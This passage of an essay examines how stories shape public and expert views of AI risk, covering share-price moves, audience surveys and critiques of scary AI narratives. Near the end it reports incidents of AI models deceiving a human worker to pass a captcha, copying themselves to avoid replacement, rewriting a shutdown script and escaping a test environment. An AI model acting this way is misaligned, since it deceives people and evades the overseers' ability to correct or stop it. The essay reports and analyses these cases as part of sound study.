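It does not protect households, though. Suppose that in a country with no foreign trade, households buy 70 units of output, companies invest 20 and the government buys 10. If households cut back to 60 while companies raise their investment to 35, output grows from 100 to 105 and the accounts still balance, but households are buying a seventh less than before. In Alexander's loop, the mining robots would count as investment, so the accounts could show rapid growth even if households bought nothing.

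Whether this economy breaks down depends on why the companies are investing. If they are building data centres to sell services to the public, falling wages will eventually reduce demand, investment will stop, and something like the crash described in the memo will follow. If they are building them mainly to sell to other automated companies, investment may continue without the public, which is the danger in L's story.

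Citadel Securities expects democratic governments to step in with spending and regulation long before then. They could, as the American government did when it sent money to most households during the Covid pandemic. But van Geelen and Shah presented the memo's scenario as an unlikely but costly outcome that investors should prepare for, so their argument holds if there is even a small chance that governments will act too late. Flight's argument is more persuasive as an answer to people who read the memo as a forecast.

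One response was another story, Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, which starts from the same assumptions about AI but ends in prosperity. Bloch calls the gloomy version internally consistent and claims the same rigour for his own. If both scenarios are consistent, investors can't use consistency to choose between them. They would need to know how quickly companies will replace people and what governments will do, which neither author could find out by writing a story.

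### What happened on Monday 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1.04 per cent on the first trading day after the memo appeared, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost 821 points, or 1.7 per cent. *With his tariff plan in tatters* (Edwards, 2026) reports that software shares fell 3.82 per cent and that IBM lost 13.15 per cent in its worst day since 2000. It attributes the panic to two causes, "one real and one fictitious", of which the memo was the fictitious one.

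The real cause was tariffs. On Friday the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's taxes on imports. He announced a new 10 per cent tariff the same day and raised it to 15 per cent on Saturday, so investors had both the tariff and the memo to think about over the weekend.

Other commentators explained the selling differently. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the primary reason. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, wrote more cautiously that it was "said to be" the immediate cause. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* blamed worries about AI in general. Choe's (2026) report for the Associated Press, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, did not mention the memo. It attributed the fall in cybersecurity shares to a new Anthropic tool that looks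 for security flaws in software, the fall in airline shares to a snowstorm, and a 16.4 per cent drop in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk to a disappointing trial.

The order of events that morning counts slightly against tariffs as the main cause. According to Sosnick, the market opened roughly flat and rose briefly, then fell as fears about AI spread from software companies to financial ones. But investors had been afraid of AI for weeks. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 fell 1.6 per cent on 12 February, before the memo existed, as investors sold companies that AI might undercut. Even if the memo caused all of Monday's fall, that fall was smaller than the one the same fear had caused eleven days earlier.

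Individual companies provide better evidence than the index. Small (2026) notes in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that many companies named in the memo fell sharply, including the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, which lost more than 9 per cent. CrowdStrike is a poor test, because Anthropic's new tool for finding security flaws would have hurt it anyway. The food delivery company DoorDash and the card companies Mastercard and American Express are better tests. The memo names all three as losers, and they fell by about 6 or 7 per cent, several times as much as the market. Tariffs, snow and Anthropic's tool do not explain their falls very well.

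A proper test would compare the companies in the memo with similar ones that it left out, and allow for how badly each had already been doing. Without one, the most reasonable conclusion is that the memo influenced which shares investors sold that Monday and probably added something to the overall fall. It did not start the fear of AI, and nobody can say how much of the 1.04 per cent fall it caused. Its effect on the overall market doesn't seem to have lasted, since Rennison reports that share prices recovered on Tuesday, though people went on arguing about the memo.

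That would still be a stronger effect than anything the surveys found for *Prey*, because people appear to have sold shares within hours of the market opening. But they need not have believed the memo. A trader who has to decide before everyone else does can think the story is nonsense and still sell DoorDash, expecting other traders to take it seriously. The *Financial Times*, in a passage that Edwards quotes, wrote that the market had reached a point where blog posts move shares, "or at least where people think that they do".

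## What surveys and experiments show about the public

Researchers have to ask people what they expect of AI, since the fall in share prices on 23 February did not reveal what investors expected. The answers depend heavily on the question. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, asked 60 university students in Budapest to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked the students what they thought would really happen.

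### Easy to imagine, hard to believe

The students were 19 to 23 years old. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Half gave their interviews in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other half in 2024–25.

The students described bad futures quickly and drew them mostly from films. Many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third of the students at some point named a film and relied on the interviewer to know the rest, as when one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer. They hoped for better healthcare and for robots that would wash the dishes, and very few mentioned a film that had helped them picture this.

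Most of the students readily described disasters but did not expect them to happen. They usually thought that films start from a real problem and exaggerate it. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Students who thought a film's disaster might happen usually put it 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more hopeful about AI in reaction to so much gloom, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

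Vicsek and Pinter conclude that science fiction gives people plots to think with, but that hopeful plots are missing. They call the result an "imagination gap". There is good evidence that people use these plots. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but thought it had influenced him.

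It is less clear that science fiction caused the gap. Bad futures may be easier to describe on any subject because, as one student pointed out, a story needs trouble. The interviewers did not ask about good and bad futures for another subject, such as medicine, for comparison. Someone asked to describe the worst that robots could do will also naturally think of a film. But it was useful to ask the two questions separately, because a researcher who had only counted mentions of *The Terminator* would have thought these students far more frightened than they were.

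The 2024–25 students relied on films less than the 2021–22 students did. Several of the earlier students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, while many of the later ones had used ChatGPT. The later group also talked more about misinformation and jobs. Some students thought a fluent chatbot made the films look more plausible, and others thought that using one showed how exaggerated the films were.

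### What viewers support

In February 2024 the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that do not exist yet, uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. It chose the respondents to match the population on age, gender, race, education, income and region. Films and television often make both technologies look frightening. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, for example, a man imprisons uploaded minds as servants.

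People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of mind uploading. Each step up a four-level viewing scale was associated with 0.27 points more support, on a scale from 0 to 4, so someone who watched nearly every day would score about 0.8 points higher than a similar person who hardly watched. Viewing was linked to support for making planets habitable, and to thinking that either technology was likely, only through how absorbed people felt while watching. The researchers did not ask people who rarely watched how absorbed they felt, and scored them zero, so the absorption score partly measures viewing as well.

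These results count against the view that grim fiction turns people against technology, but they do not show that fiction makes people support it. People who already like the idea may seek out the programmes, and curiosity about the future could lead people both to watch science fiction and to support the technology. The researchers controlled for age, income, religion and politics, but not for curiosity, and they asked all the questions in a single session, so it is unclear whether the viewing or the support came first.

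For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again six months later. Science fiction viewing on its own did not predict any change in support for AI. It did not predict support in March either, which makes it less likely that the films had already shaped viewers' attitudes years earlier.

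It did seem to matter when combined with other habits. The table shows the support that Brewer and colleagues' model predicts for the second interview, again on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Habit | Does not watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

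Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI, encouraged fans to take the friendly machines seriously and the menacing ones less seriously. The menacing ones may be more interesting to talk about. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but the combinations together accounted for less than one per cent of the variation in people's support.

*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian research review by Vicsek's co-author, describes an older, representative American survey of 1,541 people by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee. In 2015, about 26 per cent reported moderate or high fear of autonomous robots and AI, and people who watched more science fiction were more afraid. This need not contradict Brewer and colleagues, who asked about support for developing and funding AI, because a person can fear a technology and still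 want the government to fund research on it.

Surveys also give very different impressions of how much people think about fiction. When Brewer and colleagues asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11 per cent of people mentioned science fiction, and only 35 out of 1,936 named the Terminator or Skynet. The contrast with Budapest is probably due to method, since a single text box lets people say much less than an interview of up to an hour. Karim Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans and also found that 11 per cent described AI by referring to a fictional machine such as HAL 9000 or R2-D2. People's beliefs about AI in entertainment correlated with their beliefs about real AI, though here too either could have influenced the other.

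### Labels, reminders and a whole film

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, which they summarise on the politics site Good Authority. They varied whether the survey used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked respondents which science fiction films and series they had seen, half of them before the questions about the weapons and half afterwards.

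Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. Carpenter had already argued from earlier results that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, whatever anyone calls them. Heavy viewers of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than other people, and even more opposed if they were asked about films first. According to Pintér, people who had seen frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to object than people who had seen *Star Trek*.

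The reminder's effect is the best evidence here that fiction can change people's answers, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But it affected only the most devoted viewers, who were a small part of the sample. The result also does not show that films made them oppose the weapons in the first place, since the researchers did not control which films people had watched.

Pictures seem to need accompanying text to affect opinions about AI. In a 2021 experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues, support for AI was lowest among people who saw pictures of menacing machines such as Skynet with a text about AI's dangers, and highest among those who saw pictures of friendly robots with a text about progress. In her 2018 thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev found that these two kinds of text had almost no effect on opinions about AI.

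Very few researchers have shown people a whole story. Appel and colleagues showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a film without one, and questioned them twice. Those who saw the robot had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are, which was associated with a stronger sense that such robots were relevant to them. The design is good, but the result concerns familiarity and provides little evidence about fear.

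Another study in Pintér's review shows why a comparison film is useful. Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini questioned 128 engineering students after they had watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots. About 77 per cent thought mechanisation would fundamentally change the world by 2030. Pintér objects that the study does not report what the students thought beforehand, so nobody can tell whether the films affected their views.

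### Headlines, and an evening at Harvard

The largest experiments on frightening accounts of AI used headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI escaping control and threatening humanity, about present harms such as bias, or about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

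Hoes and Gilardi tested the common criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. People still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. One result fit the criticism. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third experiment.

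The main result is hard to interpret because the question asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. A higher answer might mean only that people now thought a catastrophe was possible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also could not show whether talk of extinction distracts governments and funders.

A longer argument seems to have more effect, at least on people who come to hear it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk that Soares gave at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Kestin, a physicist, who raised objections, and afterwards took questions. Before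 and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies could carry on largely unimpeded.

Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from around 50 per cent to around 70 per cent. The form offered only seven wide bands, so moving up one band in the middle counts as 20 points. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. People who knew little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their answer and none raised it.

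Kestin and Soares had no control group and did not survey the audience again later. People who have just listened to an author may feel some pressure to agree with him, even on an anonymous form, and this audience was unusual. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their median answer was 5 per cent.

The Harvard survey cannot show that argument works better than fiction, because nobody gave a similar audience a story instead. There is some reason to expect that it does. The Budapest students could discount a film on the grounds that films need conflict. Soares's listeners had to find something wrong with his argument to dismiss it, and Kestin had already raised some of the obvious objections and let Soares answer them. The experts may have been better able to find faults, although two people changing their minds is far too little evidence to support a conclusion.

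### How a story could change a judgement

The simplest proposed explanation is that people tend to think an event more likely when an example comes to mind quickly, and films provide vivid examples. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*, a paper about technology that people put inside their bodies, applies this idea to microchips. The more often people see a story in which a chip tracks its wearer, the more easily they remember it, and it can shape what they think real chips do, even though few would say that their beliefs come from films.

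News coverage can spread a film's imagery to people who never saw it. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told *Scientific American* ("How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI") that when the group started talking about the subject, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

In an interview, one student in Budapest said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* were her first thoughts, but on reflection she decided that things would not happen that way. So a film can come to mind first without determining what someone believes will happen. The interview cannot rule out that seeing the films left her more worried than she would otherwise have been.

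Another proposal, which media researchers call cultivation, is that years of similar programmes slowly change what seems normal. This is hard to test, because the six months between Brewer and colleagues' interviews are short compared with a lifetime of television. Portrayals of AI in science fiction also vary, and a viewer may have grown up seeing plenty of both Skynet and Data, the kindly android in *Star Trek*.

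Researchers have also proposed that absorption in a story, or "transportation", may lead people to accept more of what it implies, because they have less attention left for arguing with it. The Qualtrics survey fits this, but in that survey absorption was associated with enthusiasm for the technology. If absorption has any effect, it probably strengthens whatever a viewer finds exciting, which may not be the lesson the writer intended.

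The three proposals imply different patterns. An effect of recall should weaken when a fresher example comes along, as ChatGPT may have been for the later Budapest students. Cultivation should build up over decades, while absorption should vary by story and viewer. No study here follows people for long enough, or uses enough different stories, to distinguish between the proposals.

### What people are afraid of

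In May 2026, King's College London published a survey on AI and work in Britain. Bobby Duffy, a co-author, told Euronews (2026) that people were watching AI develop "with more fear than excitement", mainly because of jobs. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports that one in five people, and one in three university students, expected AI to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. Half thought the result would be worse than an ordinary recession, because AI would keep improving and displacing workers before they could recover.

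Stories of robot revolt, such as the Terminator films, are a poor explanation for this fear of job loss because they are not about layoffs. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" matches the fear much better, but so do news reports about layoffs, and people can worry about their jobs without being influenced by fiction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action.

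The worry about work predates ChatGPT. In the 2019 study *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked a representative sample of the British public about four hopes and four fears for AI. The fears were that people would lose their identity, become useless, grow apart from one another or face an AI uprising. Ideas about automation were the best known, ahead of the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. Only two of the hopes, for an easier life and a longer one, excited people more than they worried them.

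Jenny Kitzinger argued in 2010 that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, because blaming films for public fears lets them avoid answering the public's objections. She and Emma Hughes had earlier run 20 focus groups in Britain on subjects such as genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. Participants often mentioned science fiction, but they tended to use it as a joke or a quick illustration of a view they already held. Her argument is a good reason to be cautious about blaming *The Terminator* for the British figures. Vicsek and Pinter add that a real danger may be easier to dismiss if it resembles a film.

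### An experiment nobody has run

None of these studies separates stories of empty machine worlds, grey goo or paperclips from stories of robot revolt. Cave and Coughlan come closest, since they asked about uselessness and uprising separately, but they presented only the ideas and did not test the effect of stories. Stories of kinds other than robot revolt appear only in passing, as when one student in Budapest feared a future in which people sit at home all day as they do in *WALL-E*.

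Counting film titles does not separate them either. Fifteen people in Brewer and colleagues' survey named *I, Robot*. In the 2004 film of that name, a central computer seizes power to protect people from themselves, much as Williamson's humanoids do. The survey does not show whether those 15 people remembered a warning about protection or a crowd of hostile robots.

A suitable experiment would assign people at random to six groups. Four groups would each read a story on a different theme (a robot revolt, an abandoned machine world, grey goo or a paperclip maximiser). A fifth would read the argument behind the paperclip maximiser without characters or plot, and a sixth would read a story without machines. Each kind of story would need several examples of similar length and quality. Otherwise, a Bradbury story might affect readers differently from a Terminator story only because it is better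 written.

Everyone would then estimate the chance of several separate outcomes, such as machines attacking people out of hostility, or an AI causing a disaster by carrying out its instructions. They would answer again six weeks later. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, divided by the usual spread of people's answers. The two constants give a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference. If d is 0.2, which is a small effect, each group needs 392 people and the whole experiment needs 2,352. If a quarter of them ignore the second questionnaire, the researchers should start with about 3,100, which is fewer than the 4,800 people in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment.

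If frightening stories only put people in a gloomy mood, all four kinds should raise every estimate by about the same amount. If readers learn something specific, the paperclip story should raise the estimate for disastrous obedience but barely change the estimate for hostile machines. A comparison with the group that read the plain argument would show whether the plot added anything.

The influence of revolt stories would be the hardest to measure. Almost everyone already knows the plot of *The Terminator*, including people who have never seen it, and at Harvard the newcomers changed their views most. If a revolt story changed nobody's estimate, it might have no influence, or it might have had all its influence years ago. Far fewer people know "Autofac" or "There Will Come Soft Rains", so researchers could still find plenty of readers who are new to the idea.

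## What AI researchers and builders take from the stories

AI researchers would be poor subjects for such an experiment, because many already know the stories. One of Britain's main AI research centres has named two communal areas after the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Iain M. Banks. One researcher took this as a signal that she ought to read them, as Dillon reports in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022).

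### Twenty researchers and their reading

Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about what they read for pleasure. In *What AI researchers read*, they describe six areas where literature plays a part: research topics, choice of career, belonging to a community, explaining the work to outsiders, ethical thinking, and imagining the societies the research might lead to.

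The stories' clearest effect on what people did was on their choice of career. Asimov's robot stories made one interviewee want to become an expert in cognitive robotics, "the real Susan Calvin". In "The Evitable Conflict", Calvin thinks it may be wonderful that machines secretly run the world, so wanting to be her does not imply much fear of them. The stories had less effect on the research itself. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made a team working on networks think about a cooler interface, but did not give them their research ideas.

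Dillon thinks direct influence is very rare and that many famous examples are doubtful. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to *Wireless World*, though people often credit his fiction with inventing it. Marvin Minsky is a better example. He spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying and failing to design a pulley for a space elevator, an idea from Clarke's fiction.

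Twenty people are too few to represent a profession, and anyone asked how reading has influenced them will probably think of something. Still, none of the six areas is about how likely a disaster is. The researchers used fiction to think about ethics, and one named Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*. Films like *The Terminator* sometimes influenced them, but they also had to respond to these films in public, often by explaining why their work was nothing like the films.

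### What 111 experts believed

Severin Field asked more directly about the ideas that the stories dramatise. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. The table shows how many agreed with four statements, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

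| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

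The groups hardly differ over whether machines will try to preserve themselves, but they differ much more over whether people could switch the machines off. The stories also vary most on this second question.

Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of, or had only heard of, instrumental convergence, the argument for expecting self-preservation. The other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, including 21 per cent who knew it well or fairly well. Yet 51 per cent expected self-preservation, so at least 14 per cent expected it while knowing no more than the argument's name. They may have worked the idea out for themselves or picked it up from films.

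Field's wording makes it harder to tell. The full statement is that the drives will "spontaneously emerge", which sounds more like Skynet than like Bostrom's machine, which protects itself only because that helps it make paperclips. So a careful reader of "Autofac" might accept the argument and still reject the statement. Some respondents were clearly wary of the film version. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one described AI that would "develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies".

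Field suspects that sceptics often don't know the safety literature, partly because cartoonish versions of the risk, like *The Terminator*, get more attention. The figures support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried may also read more about the subject. The response rate was 10 per cent, so interest in safety may have influenced who answered.

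Field also assigned each person at random to read one of four texts: an excerpt from Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text. By the formula for the experiment on stories, comparing groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.84 or more between two texts, over four times the small effect of 0.2. The respondents found Russell's plain argument the most convincing, so there is no sign that drama works better on experts.

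### The case against fictional evidence

When Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this mistake generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating a scene from a story as an observation of real events. LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence* dates the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003, and he set out the argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

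He objects partly because writers choose plots for drama. He quotes Bostrom's remark that humanity might well go extinct suddenly and without a fight, but that nobody would enjoy the film. Fiction is therefore a biased sample of possible futures, even when the writer has done careful research.

Writers also have to choose specific details. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody that leaves the choice open, in which the hero's weapon has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of being an iron crowbar. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, even if it makes the story feel more real. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

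He also worries that one imagined case crowds out the rest. He explains this with bits of information, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking out one possibility among 1,024 takes ten bits of evidence, and eight of those are needed just to narrow the field to four. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled out one possibility without first gathering that evidence and may never think of the other 1,023.

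Yudkowsky once made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence himself. Someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers would not make people much smarter. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that he was fictional.

He also thinks a two-hour film can seriously damage a viewer's judgement. The evidence for that is weaker, because although the students in Budapest thought of *The Terminator* first, most of them did not expect it to happen. Their vague answers about good futures fit his worry about crowding out better.

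### Trying the argument on "Autofac"

People who defend the use of stories usually claim something more modest than prophecy. Dillon calls stories models of possible futures that readers can explore in detail. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that science fiction is "cultural brainstorming", though she added that it rewards drama over sensible problem solving. Ray Bradbury went further and argued that a story can prevent the future it describes, as Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* may have done, according to Kavenna's review *The Ghost in the Machine*. Nobody can test that claim, because we can't observe what would have happened if Orwell hadn't written the book.

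The modest view is that a story can show that an outcome is possible, supply a word for it, and expose an unnoticed assumption. "Autofac" is a good test of this view because its plot is unlikely but its central problem is clear.

"Autofac" is a poor forecast. Dick had to destroy the Institute's knowledge, because otherwise O'Neill would send the right signal and the story would end. The plot needs a nuclear war, factories that survive it, no one left who remembers the signals, and a shutdown condition that the factories can prevent anyone from meeting. If these were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four would be one in 16, and the tungsten and the metal seeds would lower it further. A reader thinking only of "Autofac" might also forget the Saginaw Vanguard plant, which General Motors simply closed.

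The shutdown condition in Dick's story is still worth studying, even if nothing like its plot ever happens. It rests on an unstated assumption that the evidence for stopping, other people's production, will appear whatever the network does. An engineer can check a real system for the same flaw by asking, for each condition that is supposed to stop it, whether the system could affect the measurement.

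"Autofac" is less useful for the other two purposes, showing that an outcome is possible and giving engineers a word. It shows the outcome is possible only in that its plot doesn't contradict itself. Dick could invent a self-copying factory without working out how it would copy its own instructions, a problem von Neumann had to solve. The story's word "pizzled" never caught on. "Paperclip maximiser" did, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky use it for different failures, so a shared term can also hide a disagreement.

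Yudkowsky's later work is open to his own objection. His book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains much of its case through parables. A reviewer in The Spectator noticed that the sceptics in these stories tend to scoff at a wiser character shortly before dying horribly. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, called the book partly "third-rate sci-fi". A parable about birds that care about the stones in their nests fairly explains that a mind could have strange values, but killing off the sceptic uses the plot to settle a question that still needs an argument.

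### The worker and the captcha

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that people now tell real experiments as horror stories. Her main example is a test of OpenAI's model GPT-4 that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has recounted on television and in *The New York Times*. In his version, GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a person through the site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment.

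The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, told GPT-4 to hire a human and gave it a TaskRabbit account. According to Gefter, the researchers also supplied a false name and a credit card, dealt with the site on the model's behalf, and reminded it what it was doing when it lost track. Most retellings leave this out. Gary Rivlin, quoted in the blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, writes in his book *AI Valley* that GPT-4's ability to hire a human was maybe the most frightening thing in OpenAI's report, but the researchers had arranged that part.

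The lie itself came from the model. Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) quotes OpenAI's account, in which GPT-4 reasons, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and decides to make up an excuse. Gefter accepts that the model invented the impairment. She explains that this was a statistically likely thing for it to write, because people with poor sight often complain about captchas online. She may well be right, but Harari's point that the model misled a person to get the job done still holds. He was wrong about who thought of hiring someone. *Quanta* later corrected Gefter's description of how the researchers guided the model.

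Gefter makes a similar complaint about Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. In July 2025 Hinton told an audience in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Gefter cites transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research in which people had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost". Hinton told her he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, so he may have had another test in mind. He added that any agent clever enough to set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve them.

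The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that someone sent to fetch a cup of coffee does not start accumulating all the world's resources. Gefter also consulted the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks a machine could care about surviving only if it had something like a living body that it had to maintain. He may be right about caring, but Sheckley's watchbirds fight off the engineers even though they care about nothing.

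Gefter concludes that there is no reason to fear that AIs will develop a will to live and destroy us, "unless, of course, we tell them to". That is a large exception, because Wiener's factory owner and the inventor of the humanoids caused their own disasters by telling machines what to do. The models that rewrote a shutdown script in Palisade Research's tests had been given only a few maths problems. Mitchell herself warns that if AI systems have access to people's bank accounts, "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects".

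### Did the industry write the story?

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The science writer Philip Ball thought journalists had been far too credulous, and in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) he complained that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate by exploiting old tales of intelligent machines and a myth of its own genius.

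Other critics are blunter. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising how important their work is. O'Connell argues in *For 10 years, I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) that apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's need for investment. Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, though he too thinks alarm can become a kind of salesmanship.

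The industry cannot have invented the story, since Butler told a version of it in 1863 and Wiener in 1960. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book. Companies may still have spread the story for their own purposes. If they had imposed it on the field, we might expect their employees to believe it most, but Field's industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated. This is weak evidence, because there were only about 18 of them and engineers do not usually write their companies' publicity.

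A warning can be true whatever a company's motive for repeating it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* shares Ball's distrust of the companies but takes the danger of catastrophe seriously, and asks why private firms should have such power. Ball also fears that talk of extinction draws attention away from fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this among the public but did not study governments.

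Ball is more convincing about responsibility. An OpenAI model got out of the company's sealed test environment and reached the data platform Hugging Face. News reports said it had "gone rogue". Mitchell pointed out that the usual safeguards were off and that engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. She said the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. The plot of a rogue machine leaves out these people and their mistakes. The danger is still real, though, because a machine that nobody is watching can do harm.

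### Good books, badly read

The historian Jill Lepore thinks technology leaders read science fiction badly, though she doesn't object to their reading it. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* (2026), an interview about her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, she borrows the writer Ted Chiang's argument that the modern corporation already pursues a single goal without remorse, as the paperclip maximiser does. She sees no particular reason to expect robots to behave this way, except that people who run such corporations are programming them.

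That exception is hardly reassuring, since corporations are building the most powerful AI systems. If a company can destroy a wetland for profit even though its employees can object or resign, a company without employees might be worse. Scott Alexander had this worry about an automated economy.

Lepore says that these leaders read Heinlein and Asimov and never Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin or Chiang. This is a little unfair, since Jeff Bezos cites Iain M. Banks's Culture novels and Elon Musk named three of SpaceX's landing drones after Banks's starships, according to Big Think. Both men have read more widely than Lepore allows, but they may be good examples of the misreading she describes, because Banks was a socialist and the Culture is a utopia without money.

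She also relies on fictional evidence herself. She says that natural limits always stop the machine from growing in the stories, and she sees signs of the same thing in American protests against data centres. Forster's Machine stops, but the humanoids and the Builders in *BLAME!* do not. The protests are real evidence of political resistance, but their resemblance to Forster's story doesn't make that evidence stronger.

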